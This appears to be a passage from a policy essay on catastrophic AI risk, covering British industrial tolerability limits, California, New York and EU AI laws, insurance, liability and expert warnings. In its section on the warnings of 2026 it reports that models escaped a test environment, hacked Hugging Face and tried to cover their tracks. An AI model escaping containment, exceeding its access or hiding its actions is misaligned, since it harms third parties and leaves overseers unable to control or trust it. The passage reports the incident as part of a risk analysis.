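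A decision should depend on how much an action changes the risk, and this change can be tiny even when the risk is not. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, their $400 billion package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is above Buffon's threshold. One donor or researcher might lower it by one in a billion. If a million people each ignored a contribution of that size, together they would give up the same 0.1 points. Governments can avoid this mistake by judging the programme as a whole, but an individual who contributes to it still has to decide whether a one-in-a-billion reduction justifies devoting a career to it.

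## How law and politics use tail risk

Inspectors have to decide whether a chemical plant may operate, so they can't leave open, as philosophers can, how small a risk must be before people may ignore it. British regulators set numerical limits for these decisions. The new AI laws specify how large a disaster must be but mostly omit how likely it must be.

### Tolerable risk in British industry

In the 1980s Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the authorities publish the level of risk they considered tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, did so in 1988. Some people thought that discussing such risks would only provoke objections. HSE answered that many people were worried already and ought to have an accurate account. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*,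 a 1992 version divided risks into three regions. In 2001 the regulator extended the scheme beyond nuclear power in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which gives these limits:

| Risk of death | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| One member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| An accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure |

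If a plant's risk is above the upper limits, an operator may not normally run it, however useful its products are. If the risk is below the lower limit, inspectors ask for little further action. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a safety system costs £5 million and would save one life on average, and officials value a life at £2 million. The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if officials expect operators to spend up to three times the benefit, or £6 million in this case, the operator must install it.

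The limit on large accidents is stricter than the limits on individual risk. An accident that kills 50 people and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year causes an average of one death a century. A site where 100 workers each face the maximum individual risk averages ten deaths a century, and HSE could still tolerate it. HSE's guidance on major chemical hazards, *COMAH Safety Reports*, adds that decisions about disproportionate cost should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Keeney's definition of catastrophe ranks risks in a similar way. HSE based the figure of 1 in 5,000 on the risk that the authorities had already accepted around the refineries and gas stores of Canvey Island in Essex.

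Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often gets limits on tolerable risk wrong. A limit on a plant's total risk is useless if the operator applies it to each accident scenario separately, and the same is true of a threshold for ignoring small probabilities.

Published forecasts of AI risk fall on both sides of the British limits. The 2022 tournament's AI experts gave a median extinction risk of 3% by 2100. That averages to a risk of death of about 1 in 2,600 a year for each person, which is unacceptable by HSE's standard for the public. The superforecasters' 0.38% averages to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is tolerable if developers take every reasonable precaution. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage at roughly 4% a year,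 about 200 times HSE's limit for large accidents. But that limit applies to one industrial site, while LEAP's figure covers all AI worldwide and includes disasters in which nobody dies.

The method stops working altogether for extinction. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 8 billion people must have an annual probability below one in 800 billion. No accident record or safety calculation could show that AI or any other technology meets that limit, so regulators would have to ban the technology or ignore the limit.

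### AI laws that define the harm but not the odds

California's main AI safety law uses the same casualty figure as the British limit. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

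The threshold fell from more than 100 people to 50 during the negotiations, according to the California Assembly's analyses. The draft with the higher threshold also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers have had to do the following since January 2026:

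1. publish a safety framework and transparency reports;
2. share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state;
3. report critical safety incidents;
4. protect employees who raise concerns.

Goodwin describes SB 53 as milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A developer can release a model it considers dangerous and still comply, as long as it follows its own published framework and describes the risk honestly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the law relies mostly on publicity.

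New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That phrase describes how the developer's conduct must be linked to the harm and does not limit how often disasters may happen. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

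The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, test the models and report serious incidents.

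A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply. It lists four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one, a developer estimates the probability and severity of harm, compares the estimate with a limit it set in advance, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a phrase such as "unlikely".

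| Rule | Harm covered | Probability | Comparison with benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's limit on large accidents | 50 or more deaths | At most 1 in 5,000 a year | Only below the limit |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | "Foreseeable and material" | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | "Unreasonable risk" | Only as far as "unreasonable" implies one |
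| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Part of the definition of risk, with no number | None in the definition |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks | Developer estimates it and sets the limit | None required |

Leaving out the probability is defensible for a law that mainly requires companies to disclose information. Expert estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, and a statutory limit of 0.1% a year, for example, would lead to constant disputes about whether a model exceeded it. Publishing a safety plan costs little, so the requirement is worthwhile even if the risk is small. Banning a model on the same wording would be harder to justify, because officials could call almost any conceivable disaster foreseeable. The Code's approach has a different weakness, since two companies can measure the same risk, set different limits and reach opposite decisions.

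The American definitions also leave out disasters that build up gradually, such as mass unemployment or a slow concentration of political power, because these would not come from a single incident. The EU's wording is broad enough to include them, but the Code's four named risks mostly don't cover them.

### Federal cost-benefit guidance

American federal agencies usually have to compare the benefits and costs of major rules. They follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The guidance does not bind Congress or the states, so nobody had to apply it to SB 53.

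The 2003 version treats a catastrophe like any other uncertain outcome. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, agencies should give probability distributions where they can, including averages, medians, and high and low estimates. They discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, so avoiding a disaster 50 years from now counts for 23% of its value at the lower rate and 3% at the higher.

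If an agency cannot estimate a benefit, the circular recommends a break-even calculation. Suppose a safety rule costs $2 billion a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points, and officials can judge whether that is plausible. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, a reduction of 0.002 percentage points is enough. Break-even analysis is a sensible way to use poor information, but it doesn't remove the problem Weitzman identified, because the answer still depends on how bad the analyst assumes the worst case could be.

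The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. It lowered the main discount rate to 2%, which raises the present value of avoiding a disaster in 50 years to 37% of the damage avoided, and gave agencies more room to allow for risk aversion. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to restore the 2003 version. The same order required agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to bring the total cost of new rules, minus savings from repeals, well below zero, with exceptions such as national security. Only costs count towards that target, so a rule that prevented a catastrophe could pass the circular's cost-benefit test and still make the target harder to meet.

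### Why insurers avoid the tail

Insurance could put a price on tail risk without a government having to estimate it. Insurance works best when losses are small, frequent and independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 through a software fault. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the faults are independent, $13 million covers the claims in more than 99% of years. If the firms all use the same AI model, so that any fault hits all of them at once, the expected payment is still $10 million a year. But the insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which could bankrupt it.

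Insurers also have little evidence about how likely such a failure is. EconoFact considers past data on AI harms a weak basis for predicting the most important future ones, because the technology changes quickly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. CSIS's cheapest proposal is a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system for reporting aviation safety problems. That would help with common losses, but less with disasters that don't resemble any incident in the database.

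Another proposal is to pass the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but absorb losses if a specified disaster happens. These bonds already cover hurricanes and some cyberattacks. Investors like them partly because a hurricane has little effect on the rest of their portfolio, but an AI disaster might also crash the stock market. Investors can lose only what they put in, so any damage beyond that falls on someone else.

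### The nuclear liability cap

The United States faced the same difficulty with reactors. Insurers would not offer unlimited cover in the 1950s, and manufacturers would not build without it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit the industry's liability for accidents. Today each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

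The cap is about a tenth of what Fukushima cost in Wheatley and colleagues' database. If the power law they fitted to accidents above $20 million applied to American reactors, about one such accident in 40 would exceed the cap. Costs above the cap would make up nearly half of the expected loss, even if no accident could cost more than Fukushima. A clear advantage of the shared fund is that every owner loses money if another is careless. But the cap spares the industry from paying the full cost of the worst accidents, so owners have less reason to prevent them than society does.

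A liability law without a cap has a similar gap, because companies can't pay more than they own. Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected payment is only $1 billion. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover the costs of AI disasters and charge developers above a certain size a compulsory fee based on the risk they create. Developers of more dangerous systems would then pay more before anything went wrong. Officials would need to judge which systems are more dangerous, but a rough ranking would be enough to give developers some reason to be careful. Trout concedes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe, so the argument about sparing public budgets does not apply to that case.

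### Making insurers imagine an AI disaster

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers had almost no data from which to price terrorism. Congress created a programme in 2002 under which they must offer cover to businesses, while the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose copying one part of it, an annual exercise called the data call:

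1. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.
2. Insurers estimate their losses from property damage, lost business and injured workers. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for the smallest insurers.
3. They work out how much they, their competitors and the government would each pay.
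4. An outside organisation combines the answers and sends anonymous totals to the Treasury.

At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. One scenario, in which an attack on nuclear plants released a large amount of radiation, produced losses above $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version could be worthwhile even if its estimates were poor. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to suggest precautions too, since people who describe a disaster in detail tend to notice ways to prevent it.

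They acknowledge that an AI disaster, unlike a bomb in one city, could spread around the world and set off others. They answer that insurers would be familiar with many of the consequences, whether or not AI caused them, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001. That is a fair reason to try the idea for cyberattacks and infrastructure failures.

Their claim that underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes is less convincing. In the data call, insurers estimate the damage from a given scenario but not its probability. The expected yearly cost of a $240 billion loss is $240 million if its annual probability is 0.1% and $2.4 billion if it is 1%. Combining the exercise with forecasts could fill this gap, but it still could not cover extinction, because there would be no claims to pay afterward.

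### A minister's economic case

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a member of Australia's government, argues that markets and governments both spend too little on preventing extinction. The lecture he gave on 21 May 2026 appears as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh starts from the usual way economists add up welfare over time and includes a term for survival:

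W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

Here E is the expected value, cₜ is consumption at time t, u is the utility of that consumption, and ρ is the discount rate. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession or a war lowers cₜ for a while before it recovers, whereas extinction makes every later term zero.

Leigh treats the risk as a balance between dangerous capability, which for AI includes more powerful and autonomous models, and defensive capacity, which includes safety research, testing and institutions willing to slow a release. Companies earn money and countries gain power from capability, while much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and to people not yet born. Each country can also hope that others will pay for defence. Voters rarely reward a politician for preventing a disaster, and future generations cannot vote, sue or buy insurance.

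This argument explains well why spending on safety may be too low, but not by how much. Leigh cites Jones's spending results and Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, including a roughly 10% chance from AI. The argument does not depend on those exact figures, since competition can lead to underspending even if the risk is small.

Leigh argues less convincingly that uncertainty is itself a reason to do more, because nobody can learn from an extinction. If extinction is a loss of fixed size, only its average probability matters. He also warns that official estimates may be too low, but the lack of a record could equally make them too high.

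Leigh's main proposal is that governments ask how each frontier technology affects the hazard rate, as well as jobs and growth. Leigh adds that a society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made a much less impressive bargain than its national accounts suggest. Whether the bargain is bad depends on the initial risk. With Jones's figures at γ = 2, and counting only people alive today, doubling everyone's consumption would justify doubling a one-off extinction risk if that risk starts below about 7%, so a rise from 1% to 2% would be acceptable but a rise from 10% to 20% would not. Leigh's question is a useful addition to a policy review, but officials would still need to decide how much extinction risk to accept for a given amount of growth.

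Leigh says he is not advocating a single policy, but he suggests that a country of Australia's size specialise in one part of AI safety, such as testing or biosecurity, within the international network of safety institutes. The suggestion is modest compared with the stakes he describes, and probably realistic for a minister in a medium-sized country.

### The warnings of 2026

The most prominent warnings of 2026 came from people who build AI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. About 700 agents had then hacked the AI firm Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *What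 are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

On 6 September Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of his posts had 24 million views (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

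Other researchers supported Coxon, including Hubinger, whose estimate of a risk above 10% within a decade made headlines. Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams. That qualification implies that the main concern is future models and that companies and governments have some time to act.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk referred to his 2014 warning that it could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", although he was open to guardrails, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

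Trump's position was at odds with public opinion. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, so the range does not show a trend. In a survey of national security specialists, IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* found that 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing to keep America's lead, which is in effect a personal tolerability limit. The survey closed before the year's loss-of-control incidents.

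### What AI researchers think

Researchers outside the leading companies' safety teams are also uneasy. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in an autumn survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

An earlier survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. The team ran the survey because they suspected that a few powerful voices making extreme promises and threats dominated public debate. They read and coded thousands of written answers by hand. Their summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes respondents' worries as much more varied and immediate than human extinction.

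The two results are compatible. A researcher may want slower development because of fraud, job losses or badly tested software, and someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation when asked what worries them. The timing also differs, since O'Donovan and colleagues published in March, months before the hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation. It is therefore hard to infer from support for slowing down that most researchers expect a catastrophe, or from a list of everyday worries that they dismiss the risk.

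Surveys that ask directly about extinction have their own problems. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in one because it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. Thomas Dietterich, another researcher, thought almost any answer to some of the survey's questions could support an alarming conclusion.

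### What a doom figure is for

Harford has a different objection to exchanging such figures. He writes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. One of his examples is an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer saved himself by saying that he would die three days before the king.

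Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. Harford describes strategists at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but did not consider whether customers would get it from mainframes, laptops or game consoles. A perfect forecast could still have led them to build the wrong product. Similarly, a government with an accurate estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe would still not know whether to restrict model weights, secure laboratories or negotiate with China.

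The comparison is a good one, but the figures are still useful. A government needs a description of how a disaster might happen in order to choose among precautions, and some idea of its probability in order to decide how much to spend on them. The weakness in the public debate is that people often quote a total probability without giving the scenarios behind it or saying how any proposed policy would change it.

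Harford also suspects that AI companies' warnings draw attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Other critics say such warnings distract from AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, fraud and misinformation. If they are right, tail-risk framing, which presents a technology mainly by its rare worst outcomes, has a drawback even when the tail risk is real.

### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

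The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about different risks.

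The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People in every group were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and a new fear displaces an old one.

However, worrying about two things at once is easier than dividing a budget, a newspaper's front page or a committee's time between them. The participants only read a few headlines and rated their concern, so distraction could still happen where money, space or time is limited. The experiments also measured immediate reactions, which may differ from the effects of hearing about extinction for several years.

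Recent legislation gives little sign of a strong trade-off between addressing catastrophic risks and addressing more ordinary harms. A few weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, he signed another law to protect children and other users of companion chatbots. The EU's AI Act covers discrimination and consumer safety as well as systemic risk. These two examples show that legislators can address both kinds of harm, but not what they would have done without the discussion of catastrophic risk.

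### Who gains from alarm

Policy proposals from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, show why companies' warnings attract suspicion. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described political institutions as very slow and called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

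Both accusations are plausible. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new one can. In a survey by the US Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), 46% of experts expected that only a few actors would still be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, and costly rules could make that more likely.

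The details of a rule affect how much it protects established companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups avoid most of the cost. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model would favour incumbents much more. Legislators can therefore accept a warning from Anthropic without adopting the remedy it would prefer.

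Self-interest also doesn't fully explain who gives these warnings. Coxon gave up a job and denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt". *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools that could restrict the signatories' own employers, but signing it committed nobody to slow down. A warning is better evidence when the person has to give something up to make it and would probably have stayed silent if the danger were small. By that standard, a resignation is better evidence than a chief executive's essay, though among thousands of employees a few may resign over mistaken fears.

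People can also check the claim itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about whether AI systems are close to building their own successors. In the ABC7 San Francisco article, Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University says he has not seen a compelling account of how an existential disaster could happen, and points to the shortage of chips and data centres. Developers can answer these objections with evidence, but an accusation of bad motives gives them nothing to test.

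### When nothing happens

Even a well-founded warning of an unlikely catastrophe will usually look wrong afterwards. If the chance of catastrophe in the next decade is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the decade passes without one and people remember the warnings as hysteria.

A quiet decade should only slightly lower a careful listener's confidence in a warning of moderate risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% a decade or zero. After a quiet decade, the chance that the warning was right falls only from 50% to 47%. If the warning had been of a 90% risk, that chance would fall to 9%. Advocates who exaggerate therefore lose far more credibility after a quiet decade than those who give a moderate figure. They may also discredit the moderate advocates, since the public rarely remembers who gave which number.

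Quiet periods can also result from precautions. Leigh describes SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks as warning shots before Covid, yet many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. Each outbreak that stayed small gave governments a reason to prepare but also made preparation seem less urgent.

Routine duties are less vulnerable to this than public alarm is. Insurers complete the terrorism data call every year whether or not there has been an attack, and a British plant operator must keep the risk below the limit even after decades without an accident. SB 53's reporting duties could work the same way for AI. They would also give the public smaller incidents to judge, so trust in the warnings would not depend entirely on whether a catastrophe happens.
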